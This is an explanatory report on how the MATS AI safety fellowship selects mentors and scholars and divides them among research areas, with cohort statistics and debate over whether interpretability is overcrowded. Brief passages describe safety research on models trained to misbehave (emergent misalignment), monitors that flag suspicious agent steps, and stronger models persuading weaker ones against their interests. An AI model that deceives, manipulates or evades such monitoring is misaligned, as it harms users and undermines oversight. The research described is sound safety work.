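# How MATS divides its scholars among AI safety research areas, and the debate over crowded areas

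## What is MATS, and how does it decide which research its scholars do?

MATS is a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It is an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Each participant works on a research project under a mentor, who is an experienced researcher, and MATS provides housing, a stipend, computing power and a research manager. MATS long called its participants scholars and now calls them fellows. It aims to solve "the talent bottleneck in AI safety and security", according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and by its count 75% of alumni now work in that area.

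A MATS cohort lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The autumn 2026 program ran for 10 weeks, and the one starting in January 2027 will run for 12, at 40 hours a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Scholars with a strong project and their mentor's support can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted.

The program began as a trial that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran in late 2021. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (Ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced it as "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", centered on a single researcher, Hubinger. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 scholars and 7 mentors for the first full-scale cohort. Summer 2023 had 60 scholars. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives about 120 scholars and 100 mentors for that summer, the largest cohort up to then. The name changed from SERI MATS to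 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and then to Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. The last change is recent, since a mailing-list notice from November 2025, DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), still has the old name.

Ryan Kidd co-founded MATS and is its chief executive and president, according to MATS. He also managed and edited the two posts that explain the most about how the program selects people. The posts are unusually detailed, but they are the organization's account of itself.

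### The research areas

A scholar joins a stream, which consists of a mentor or mentoring team, their research agenda, and their scholars. MATS groups the streams into broad tracks. It has redrawn the tracks several times, though the underlying research areas have changed less.

Interpretability explains a model's behavior by studying its internal workings. Nina Panickssery, a scholar in summer 2023, found that adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Meta's language model Llama 2 made it show more or less of a chosen trait, such as flattering the user. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of this area, tries to identify the specific internal computations behind a behavior. One example is *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 post listed on the *MATS Program* page of LessWrong, a forum where many scholars publish. It found that a small model that learned to predict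 legal moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the board with many small local rules instead of a single procedure.

Evaluations are tests and demonstrations of what a model can do or tends to do, especially where that is dangerous. *Me, Myself, and AI*, a paper by MATS scholars, tests how much a language model knows about itself and its situation, such as whether it can tell that it is a language model. In work on model organisms, researchers deliberately train a model to have a bad trait so that they can study it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a June 2025 post on the same LessWrong index, researchers trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too.

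Oversight and control covers how to supervise models that may know more than their supervisors and how to limit the harm that an untrustworthy model could do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (February 2024) is an oversight paper in which two language models argue for opposing answers and a judge who cannot see the source text picks between them. *Ctrl-Z* (April 2025) is a control paper about what to do when a monitor flags an AI agent's next step as suspicious. Its protocol samples that step from the agent again and uses the new samples to decide how to proceed.

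Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and optimization are. A typical paper, *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (May 2024), studies how agents that learn according to one mathematical theory of uncertainty could bargain to reach good outcomes in repeated games. Governance is research on the laws, institutions and technical checks that shape how AI is built and used. One paper that MATS lists sets out what AI companies should disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they run only internally.

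These areas match the tracks only loosely, and model organisms are the worst match. For winter 2024-25, MATS had five tracks: oversight and control, interpretability, evaluations, governance and strategy, and agency, which included agent foundations. Model organisms had no track of their own. MATS's *AI Evaluations* page listed them among the interests of Francis Rhys Ward and of Hubinger, who was by then at Anthropic. Its *AI Oversight + Control* page listed them first among the research areas of Ethan Perez's stream, also from Anthropic. Model organisms work was therefore spread across two tracks, and can't be separated from other work in a count of that period's scholars by track.

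The winter 2027 tracks give less detail about research areas, because MATS now puts interpretability, evaluations, control, scalable oversight and model organisms into one Empirical track, the largest in the program. MATS defines this track by method, so it includes any work that relies mainly on machine-learning experiments. The other six tracks are Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* page lists several streams under two tracks.

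### Mentors first

MATS chooses mentors and gives each a number of places, and the mentors then choose their scholars. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS uses this order mainly because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. A lesser reason is that the size of a cohort depends on funding, and funders' enthusiasm depends partly on who the mentors are.

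The research mix is therefore mostly settled before anyone looks at an applicant. If four hundred people want to do interpretability and the interpretability mentors have fifteen places, fifteen people will do it. The mentors' entrance tests narrowed the selection further, since each would favor people already suited to that mentor's agenda. In winter 2023-24, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. David Dalrymple, who works on provable safety, asked for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a kind of mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance.

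The choice of mentors does not completely determine what scholars work on. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, expected each of his scholars to take one of three projects already listed, whereas Hubinger was open to anything from "very empirical" to "very theoretical". A theoretical project under Hubinger would still have counted as evaluations work.

So the choice of mentors carries most of the weight. In winter 2023-24 would-be mentors filled in a form, and the MATS executive team judged them mainly on six questions, which Rocket and colleagues listed:

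1. How much would a little more work on this agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much would MATS learn by exploring the agenda, and could it lead to a new paradigm if the field needs one?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and in mentoring?
5. What would the person do with the time if MATS did not support them?
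6. How would supporting this person and their scholars shape the ideas and the talent in the wider field?

The last two concern the whole field as well as the merit of the candidate. A mentor with a steady supply of PhD students, or with access to a company's recruiters, may gain little from MATS. A program that takes on too many mentors with one style of research may unintentionally tilt the field towards that style. Rocket and colleagues estimated that a cohort had about 60 scholars and the field had about 500 technical researchers. One cohort thus equaled about an eighth of the field, and MATS was running two a year.

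They also pointed out that what one more mentor adds depends on who is already in, so the value of a set of mentors is not the sum of their separate values. A fifth mentor on a topic may add little if the first four already cover it, or a lot if the new agenda supplies something the others lack. This is why MATS speaks of a "diverse portfolio of research bets", some of which may succeed if others fail. It also means that even a good ranking of individual mentors is not guaranteed to give the best set. MATS relied on the six questions and planned one cohort at a time, without saving much money for later ones, rather than trying to solve that problem exactly.

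MATS also influences which research its scholars do by deciding how many scholars each mentor gets. Money was short in winter 2023-24, so the executive team gave each place to the mentor for whom one more scholar seemed most valuable, up to a limit that mentors set for themselves. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth. This can distribute scholars unevenly. Nanda took 10 of that winter's 63 scholars, close to a sixth.

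### Twelve advisors and a score out of ten

Rocket and colleagues also announced that MATS would set up a board of senior researchers to help choose mentors. By winter 2024-25, MATS had set up a panel of 12 advisors for this purpose, and in January 2025 it published an explanation of how the panel worked.

The 87 prospective mentors together wanted about 223 scholars, but the cohort was only about 80. MATS listed about 100 potential advisors and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 were available. The 12 came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in more than one field, so the counts below overlap.

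| Field | Advisors (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | 6 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Alignment evaluations or demonstrations | 5 |
| Governance, national security or information security | 5 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 |
| Cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment | 3 |

Each advisor could rate an applicant from 1 to 10, give a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, state their confidence, note any conflict of interest, and add comments. Most advisors rated only applicants close to their own expertise. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.

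MATS then relied mainly on the averages, with allowance for confidence and conflicts. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone at 7 or above. It accepted some applicants between 5 and 7, partly to make the research more diverse, and said this was in part a correction for its panel's likely biases. MATS also set the cut-offs partly to fill 80 places, so they did not reflect quality alone.

Each rating describes a single applicant, so it doesn't reflect whether others already cover the same area. This overlap hardly mattered for applicants rated above 7, because MATS accepted them anyway. In the middle band, between 5 and 7, MATS could consider its whole portfolio of research and what the cohort lacked. For neglected areas, it also gave special attention to advisors who specialized in them, although agent foundations had only one such advisor.

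MATS set the number of places for each mentor using the advisors' suggestions and ratings and, for returning mentors, ratings by past scholars and MATS research managers. It then let in one late applicant because of that person's prominence in the field. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, so it gave places to other mentors and went to its waiting list, again considering diversity. The final cohort had 77 scholars. This stage also changed the mix of research areas. Interpretability had 18% of the mentors and 23% of the scholars, while governance had 16% of the mentors and 10% of the scholars.

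MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". It selects advisors, who select mentors, who select scholars, who often select their own projects. MATS staff have input at every step, but the chain is designed so that they don't need to be experts in every branch of AI safety. Outsiders, however, have to trust MATS's choice of advisors, and MATS drew complaints because it did not at first publish their names. MATS planned to use nearly the same process for summer 2025.

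### Central review of applicants

The next large change was to how applications are reviewed. Until 2025, applicants applied directly to mentors, each of whom asked their own questions and made their own decision. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, the summer 2026 cohort was the first with a centralized review, though the previous cohort's review was partly centralized.

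About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. In the first stage, they gave their background, picked tracks and took a screening test that a language model graded. In the second stage, language models scored their materials against rubrics. For the Empirical track, this produced a composite score of research skills, technical execution and soft skills, and roughly the top 600 applicants advanced. Applicants chose particular streams only in the third stage, when the mentors of those streams reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers.

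Mentors therefore kept the final choice but no longer saw most of the applicants. Their judgment still mattered a good deal among those who got through, because the composite score only partly predicted whom they would rank. When one third-stage applicant ranked by at least one stream was compared with one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher composite score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

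Screening all applicants with a single score could let through more candidates suited to one research area than to another, because the streams look for different skills. According to *MATS fellow selection*, interpretability streams gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave the most weight to software engineering and soft skills. The score would not by itself change the number of places in each area, since the streams exist before applicants choose among them.

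For winter 2027, MATS still starts with a general application, followed by central evaluations and then review by mentors. A matching process then combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings to produce one offer per successful applicant. In 2024, a scholar whom several mentors wanted could generally choose among them.

Nanda's stream runs its own selection in parallel. According to DMANET, for summer 2026 it had an earlier deadline and a five-week online trial for about 32 candidates, some of whom went on to the full program.

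## How has the mix of research changed since 2023?

In winter 2023-24, interpretability was the largest research area at MATS, with 44% of scholars' research. A year later, it had 23% of the scholars, and oversight and control had overtaken it with 31%. This is the clearest recorded change. Later changes are less certain because MATS has reported its research mix in different ways and repeatedly reorganized its tracks.

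The second column of this table states what each row counts. A dash means there is no figure for that area.

| Cohort | What the figures count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Agency | Governance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects that involved the area | a fifth (mechanistic only) | a third | – | – | – | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | Scholars' research | 44% | 18% | 17% | – | – | – |
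| Winter 2023-24 | Talks that featured the area | 52% (mechanistic: 37%) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Summer 2024 | Scholars' research, as planned | 35% | 17% | 27% | – | – | – |
| Winter 2024-25 | Scholars, by their mentor's track | 23% | 22% | 31% | 13% | 10% | – |
| Summer 2025 | Posters, by track | 15% | 20% | 30% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| Winter 2026 | Spoken estimate, unit unclear | 26% | 27% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 9% |

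### Summer 2023 to winter 2024-25

Much of the increase in interpretability between the first two rows, where it more than doubles in half a year, comes from a change in definition. The summer 2023 figure covers only mechanistic interpretability. It also counts every project that "involved" the area, so one project could count towards both mechanistic interpretability and evaluations. For the following winter, Rocket and colleagues reported that 52% of presentations featured any kind of interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. It is fairer to compare the summer figure of a fifth with the 37%, although the first is a share of projects and the second a share of presentations.

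The cohorts are also small enough that one mentor can shift the percentages. If 44% of research means 44% of the 63 scholars, about 28 of them worked on interpretability that winter. Nanda's 10 scholars would have been more than a third of that group.

For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35% and raise oversight and control to 27%, with evaluations almost unchanged at 17%. It based this plan on its research priorities and the mentors available. One of that summer's mentors counted 11 out of 39 mentors (28%) in mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 out of 23 (35%) the winter before.

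MATS was growing, so the number of scholars in interpretability could rise even as its share fell. The program had about 90 scholars in summer 2024, and the planned 35% would be 31 or 32 people, slightly more than in the winter when the share was 44%.

Winter 2024-25 (which MATS also calls Winter 2025) is the best-documented cohort. MATS counted each of the 77 scholars under their mentor's track, which put 24 in oversight and control, 18 in interpretability, 17 in evaluations, 10 in agency and 8 in governance. This time both the number and the share of interpretability scholars were well below those of the previous winter, when there were about 28. MATS describes the reduction as deliberate.

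Even within this one cohort, the order of the areas depends on whether you count scholars, mentors or mentor applicants. Interpretability ranked second among scholars, third among mentors (7 of 38, compared with 8 for evaluations), and first among the 87 people who applied to be mentors (24, or 28%).

The agency column needs particular care, since it is easy to mistake for agent foundations. In winter 2024-25 MATS used the label for four kinds of work:

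- agent foundations
- cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work together and avoid conflict
- value learning, which tries to get AI systems to learn what people want
- shard theory, which holds that training gives a system many drives that different situations trigger, instead of one overall goal

Agent foundations has no separate figure, so the 13% is only an upper limit on the share of scholars with mentors in that area.

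### Summer 2025 and winter 2026

The summer 2025 cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors. When it ended, MATS (2025) published a list of the projects by track, with 71 posters: 21 in oversight and control, 14 in evaluations, 11 in interpretability, 9 in agency, 8 in governance and 8 in security. The percentages in the table come from counting these posters and are not MATS's own figures.

Counting people instead of posters gives a somewhat different mix, because some posters have one author and others have three. Of the 88 scholars named on the posters, 30 (34%) are in oversight and control, 17 (19%) in evaluations and 16 (18%) in interpretability. On both counts, interpretability ranked third and had a smaller share than in winter 2024-25. It still depended heavily on one mentor, Nanda, who worked with 8 of its 16 named scholars.

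Model organisms posters again appear under several tracks: agency, interpretability, and oversight and control. Some other projects could also have gone under a different track. One evaluations project used interpretability methods to look inside language models for their representation of themselves. One interpretability project used simple tools built around language models to search for biases in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Mauricio Baker's two scholars both worked on how an AI developer could prove to outsiders what its computers were doing, but one poster is under governance and the other under security.

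In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said the "current program", presumably the winter 2026 cohort, was "something like" 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and about 9% security. The interviewer had suggested a breakdown by mentors, but Kidd then spoke of how many "people" were in each area, so it isn't clear whether he was counting mentors or scholars. The figures add up to 102%, which is consistent with rounding.

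If these figures are comparable with the summer 2025 posters, interpretability rose from 15% to 26% in about half a year, while oversight and control fell from 30% to 18%. Changes that large are possible because the mentors change with every cohort. But some of the difference could come from comparing posters with mentors or scholars, and one rough estimate is not enough to show that interpretability recovered. It is safer to conclude that interpretability remained a large area and that its later shares were all well below 44%.

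Governance looks much steadier, at 10% or 11% in the three most recent rows. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that its share of researchers had stayed within a few percent for two years, partly because other fellowships already specialized in governance. MATS had also struggled to find governance mentors. It approached seven for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the two cohorts starting in summer 2024, it approached 25 researchers and heard from seven more who were interested. It had at least four governance mentors for summer 2024.

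Kidd has also described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. The table can't confirm this because its columns are subjects, not methods. Agency is an imperfect proxy for theory, since four of the nine agency posters in summer 2025 were about the behavior of language models, including one on how stronger models persuade weaker ones to act against their own interests in negotiations. Agency's share hardly moved, from 13% in winter 2024-25 to about 12% in winter 2026, but the work within it could have become more experimental.

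### What applicants wanted to work on

The research mix shows which places MATS filled, so it doesn't measure what applicants would have chosen. In 2024 MATS charted the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors who had applied for summer 2024 or winter 2024-25. Interpretability was the most popular area in both groups.

The number of applicants has since grown. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the following winter and 2,210 for summer 2026. By that summer, applicants were choosing from five new tracks that did not include interpretability, so their choices can't show whether it was still the most popular area.

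MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, from the same unsigned set of analyses, counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 after removing duplicates. It gives these figures for the five tracks:

| Track, summer 2026 | Applicants who chose it | Offers to people who had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 17 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 |
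| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 |

Applicants could choose several tracks and are counted in each one they chose, so the rows overlap and are not shares of the cohort. The offers in the table add up to 186, but only 126 people received one. A person who chose both Empirical and Theory and then joined an Empirical stream still counts as one of the 36 in the Theory row.

Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen Empirical and only 19 had not, so at least 17 of the 36 who had chosen Theory had also chosen Empirical. The number who went on to do theoretical work could be much lower than 36.

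The counts in this analysis are more reliable than its commentary. The counts show that Theory had a higher pass rate than Empirical at only one of the four stages, when mentors ranked the applicants, and that Compute Infrastructure had a higher rate at none. Yet the commentary describes both as having higher pass rates than Empirical at most stages. About 6.4% of the people who chose Empirical received an offer, compared with 5.2% for Theory and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure.

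### The changing list of tracks

The summer 2025 project list adds security as a sixth track to the five from winter 2024-25, although MATS's *Summer 2025* page refers to an "established five-track structure". Descriptions of the agency track also changed. In January 2026 Kidd called it a catch-all that included research on AI sentience, which was not in the definition from a year earlier.

For summer 2026, MATS replaced all six tracks with five new ones. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the old tracks reflected different theories of how research would reduce risk, whereas MATS wanted the new ones to reflect the type of work and the type of person who does it. Interpretability and control researchers, for example, may have different ideas about what will make AI safe, but they now share the Empirical track because both mostly run experiments on models.

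MATS's web pages on its summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts can be confusing, because both include a general description of the program that lists tracks, such as "empirical" and "theory", that MATS introduced only later.

By autumn 2026 MATS had seven tracks, and it has kept them for winter 2027. That cohort will run from January 19 to April 10, 2027, according to MATS, so the available figures are for the streams on offer and not for scholars. MATS lists the streams under each track, and counting them, without three blank entries, gives these totals:

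| Track, winter 2027 | Streams | Of these, also in another track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | 13 |
| Policy and Governance | 11 | 3 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 6 | 3 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 4 | 3 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 2 |

The 74 listings cover 56 streams, because 16 streams appear twice and Matthew Gentzel's appears three times. Empirical includes 34 of the 56, or 61%. Seven of the nine Biosecurity streams are also in Empirical, as are four of the six Theory streams. The other two Theory streams belong to Richard Ngo and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

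The number of streams is a poor guide to the number of scholars because streams differ greatly in size. Anthropic's stream counts as one, but MATS describes it as a coalition of mentors whose research includes control, scalable oversight, model organisms and the internal workings of models. Its scholars choose projects after the program starts, so nobody could divide the stream among the old tracks in advance. The same was true of the summer 2026 "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations offered projects together.

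The size of the single Empirical track therefore doesn't show how it is split between interpretability, evaluations and control, or whether that split has changed. To continue the earlier series, someone would have to decide what counts as interpretability and then classify the projects one by one. Nanda's stream now includes work that reads and edits a model's written reasoning without examining its internal workings. Some interpretability work is also outside the Empirical track. MATS describes ARC's work as a theoretical approach to "mechanistically explaining neural network behavior", but lists ARC's stream only under Theory.

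## Does the weight on interpretability and experiments distort the field?

People who say that too many researchers are going into an area may mean that it has more trained people than jobs or mentors, that one more person would do more good elsewhere, or only that more people apply than get in. The criticism that MATS distorts the field depends on the second meaning, but most of the figures concern the other two.

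Applications are the easiest measure of crowding to count, but they matter least. In summer 2026, every MATS track had many more applicants than places. The Empirical track was the most popular, but about 6.4% of the people who chose it received an offer, the highest rate of the five tracks. By that measure it was the least crowded, although applicants could choose several tracks and some of those offers may have been for work in another one.

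The value of one more researcher depends on how much the area matters as well as on how many people it already has. Suppose that an area with n researchers produces value w·ln(n), where w stands for the area's importance and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the workforce then adds the same amount of value, so each newcomer adds a little less than the one before. One more researcher adds about w/n. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

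| Area | Importance (w) | Researchers (n) | Value of one more (w/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large area | 4 | 200 | 0.020 |
| Small area | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Small area after growing | 1 | 60 | 0.017 |

With 40 people in the small area, a newcomer should go there. With 60, the newcomer should choose the large area, even though it still has more than three times as many people. The two are equally good when the large area has four times as many researchers, because it is four times as important. A crowded area can therefore still be the better choice, and the dispute turns on w. (The formula also assumes that returns fall from the start. An area that needs a minimum number of people before it produces anything would behave differently.)

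### How much MATS can shift the field

MATS had warned that it could unintentionally tilt the field. At the time, one cohort equaled about an eighth of the field's technical researchers, and the ratio has probably risen since. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs). MATS had 98 scholars in summer 2025, about a sixth as many. The same analysis estimates that the technical workforce is growing by 21% a year, or a little over 100 people, while MATS's winter 2024-25 and summer 2025 cohorts had 175 scholars in total. Some of them were already in the field, some worked on governance and some have probably left, but a program of this size can affect how the field divides among research areas.

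These field sizes are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn, published research and a final intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept going up and suggested that the true current figure could be 50% to 100% higher. If the field had 1,200 people, the summer 2025 cohort would be about a twelfth of it.

A commenter on MATS's summer 2023 retrospective objected more specifically to that cohort's mix of final projects, a third of which involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth mechanistic interpretability. The commenter saw signs of "Goodharting", or pursuing a convenient measure of success until it stops tracking the real goal. Here the convenient measure would be legible results with quick feedback, and more speculative and neglected agendas would lose out. When someone asked what the shares should have been, the commenter guessed half as large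 or less, especially for evaluations.

Kidd replied that MATS was mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on AI systems built much like today's. Kidd argued that projects that frequently "touch reality" often do the most to reduce risk. MATS supported speculative agendas as a hedge and for what it might learn from them. That cohort included agent foundations and cooperative AI. Kidd also said that funders' preferences, which MATS largely shared, partly shaped the choice of mentors.

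This is a good reason to value experiments, since they can show that an idea is wrong. It doesn't tell us whether a third and a fifth are better shares than a sixth and a tenth, and neither side had evidence for its numbers. The remark about funders supports the critic a little, because it implies that an area's size partly reflects what funders like. But MATS had turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor, so it was not rejecting many theorists.

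The complaint came up again in November 2025, in an online discussion about MATS's recruitment started by Simon Lermen, who had been a scholar in summer 2023 and summer 2025. One commenter counted six mentors in or near agent foundations in an early cohort, probably the third, when MATS had fewer mentors overall. The latest list had five mentors under "Agency", but the commenter thought only two worked on the principles of agency. Two others worked on AI agents and one mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. If the count is right, agent foundations shrank considerably. MATS's published shares can't confirm this, because they start later and combine agent foundations with other work.

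Another commenter had worried about the winter 2023-24 cohort because, by their estimate, a third to a half of its projects were in mechanistic interpretability. In the commenter's view, strong engineers were entering the area without the skills to judge how useful it was, and were relying on a few senior researchers for that judgment. The commenter thought the field would now be meaningfully worse off if this had continued, and credited MATS with changing course.

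### The pull of easier problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, a theorist who had mentored at MATS, tries to explain why a whole field might drift this way. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth imagines two graduates who enter the field through MATS or a similar route. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, makes no headway in the first few months, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between models and soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is producing something, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes catastrophe less likely. When this happens with many people, the field fills with whatever is easiest to make progress on.

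The second part of Wentworth's explanation is psychological. A newcomer notices the hard part of a problem, doesn't see how to start on it, turns to an easier version, and then finds a reason why the easier version is useful. Wentworth blames recruitment from university effective altruism clubs, whose members mostly lack the technical background to see how to start on the hard part. He would rather recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc.

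The selection story is plausible for a program like MATS. Ten or twelve weeks is a short time to make progress on a hard theoretical problem, and scholars need a strong project to stay longer. But Wentworth concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones to work on, and he doesn't try to prove that most researchers are working on the wrong ones. Under the model, researchers would crowd around tractable problems whether or not those problems matter, so the crowding isn't evidence of whether they do.

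Later reviewers disagreed about the post. One said that much of this "streetlighting" was correctly prioritizing work by tractability, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Another found the account of the recruiting pipeline insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following well-developed curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly. An organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises, objected to blanket dismissals of mainstream work and said that alarming demonstrations probably influence policy. If so, an evaluation could be valuable without solving any part of alignment.

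### Ideas and execution

In the Lermen discussion, one defender of selecting scholars for technical skill said that the field once needed people who could weigh rival alignment strategies, but that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out. Alignment research also increasingly involves complicated training setups, which favors scholars with strong technical skills.

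Two people disagreed about whether the field was short of good ideas. One said that senior researchers had long had more ideas than they could pursue, but that the field still needed people who could judge which directions were worthwhile. The other thought the field lacked ideas likely to solve alignment. They may have been using "good idea" in different senses, since a researcher can have many worthwhile experiments in mind without having a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

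Employers' views support both sides of the debate. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. At the time, technical organizations strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But most interviewees expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Teichman also suggested that training people to set agendas might do more for the field than adding people to existing agendas.

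A scholar's career should last much longer than two years, so today's hiring preferences are a weak reason to train mainly executors. The forecast may also be wrong, since it comes from a small set of interviews. Someone who has run many experiments may be better placed to propose a new agenda than someone who has run none.

### Careers at frontier labs

Before the winter 2023-24 career fair, 23 scholars told MATS which organizations they most wanted to see there. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular choices. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, doubted that most scholars would be more useful at these labs than at the British and American government AI safety institutes, the evaluation nonprofit METR, or new organizations. He argued that the labs could already hire and pay for top technical talent much more easily than governments could.

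Nanda, who admitted to a bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the scholars' preference. He argued that whoever builds artificial general intelligence will need an excellent alignment team, that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and that labs are good places for newcomers to learn engineering. He added that the choices matched the scholars' research, because interpretability was the largest area in that cohort and the labs had some of the best interpretability teams, whereas METR and the government institutes basically did evaluations.

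Akash answered that MATS selects both the mentors and the scholars, so it has a lot of influence over what the scholars want. This is a fair reply to Nanda's last point, which treats the research mix as fixed, but it doesn't address the other points. The survey was also weak evidence for the argument, because it asked who should come to a career fair, not where scholars hoped to work.

Others worried that scholars were choosing labs for money and prestige. Kidd cited mentors' ratings of how strongly each scholar was motivated by reducing AI risk, in which 85% of scholars scored at least 6 out of 10. Among those who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd thought lab mentors were rating more strictly, or their scholars were less motivated by reducing AI risk, or probably both. The low-scoring group had at most nine people, so the difference is weak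 evidence about labs in general.

Wentworth has a different worry, that a company racing to build advanced AI will favor whichever theory of safety lets it keep racing. If so, a scholar's good motives would not be enough, because the employer would still decide which research agendas grow.

### Jobs and mentors

In MATS's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), Kidd responded to people who thought that programs like MATS were growing the field too fast. One concern was that there would not be enough jobs. Kidd replied that three alumni had already started teams or organizations that could hire others, including Apollo Research, and expected more employers and funders to arrive. Kidd added that alumni who went back to academia or industry could still be successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills for later.

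Another concern was that MATS would train people who then made AI more capable. Kidd thought that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, and guessed that it would take five to ten typical capabilities researchers to offset the work of one typical scholar in safety. In a later comment, Kidd said that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on capabilities.

Critics also feared that scholars would defer to their mentors and stop questioning basic assumptions, a concern similar to the later complaint about mechanistic interpretability. MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", required each of them to explain in a written plan how their project would reduce a particular risk, and mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show whether scholars became more independent.

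The later evidence on jobs is fairly encouraging. MATS (2026) broke down 106 responses to a 2025 alumni survey by cohort, and its table shows that between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents were working at AI safety organizations. Its written summary gives a lower range, "50–80%+", without explaining the difference. The survey was voluntary, successful alumni were more likely to answer, and some cohorts had only four or six respondents. MATS also reports that 80% of the alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety.

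Mentors are scarcer. Teichman found that organizations lacked senior people to supervise juniors and therefore hired only those who needed little supervision. In this sense, technical AI safety does have an oversupply of junior researchers. But neither source breaks its results down by research area, so they aren't evidence that interpretability has a worse shortage of jobs or mentors than control or theory. Having a job also doesn't prove that the work is valuable, because if funders and labs favor the wrong areas, people in those areas will find jobs easily.

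### How many people work in each area

Two recent counts show where the field's researchers are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts each organization in a single category, and the first column below totals the figures for its active organizations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives estimates for narrower agendas, whose researchers overlap, so adding its figures together would count some people more than once.

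| Area | *Field Growth Analysis*, FTEs | *Shallow review*, FTEs for selected agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Reverse engineering 100–200; sparse coding 50–100 |
| Evaluations | 100 | Capability evaluations 100+ |
| Control | 11 | Control 5–50 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Natural abstractions 1–10; learning-theoretic agenda 3 |

The first column obviously misclassifies some researchers. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers as interpretability, although the company also works on control and oversight, and all 30 of Google DeepMind's as miscellaneous, although they include Nanda's interpretability team. Still, no plausible correction would bring the counts for interpretability and agent foundations close together.

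By this count, interpretability makes up about 20% of the technical field. Its share at MATS was 23% of scholars in winter 2024-25 and 15% of posters in summer 2025, so MATS was no longer giving it much more weight than the field did. Agency made up 13% at MATS in both cohorts, while the nearest equivalents in the field (agent foundations, multi-agent alignment and value learning) add up to 22 FTEs, or about 4%. The categories don't match exactly, but recent cohorts seem to have slightly offset the field's imbalance.

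That is not a full defense, because a program that roughly copies the field's proportions will preserve them even if they are wrong. Under the w/n formula, with 122 researchers in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations, interpretability would have to be about 15 times as important for one more person to be equally valuable in each. Wentworth would presumably find that ratio absurd, but someone who thinks agent foundations has almost no chance of influencing real AI systems could easily accept it.

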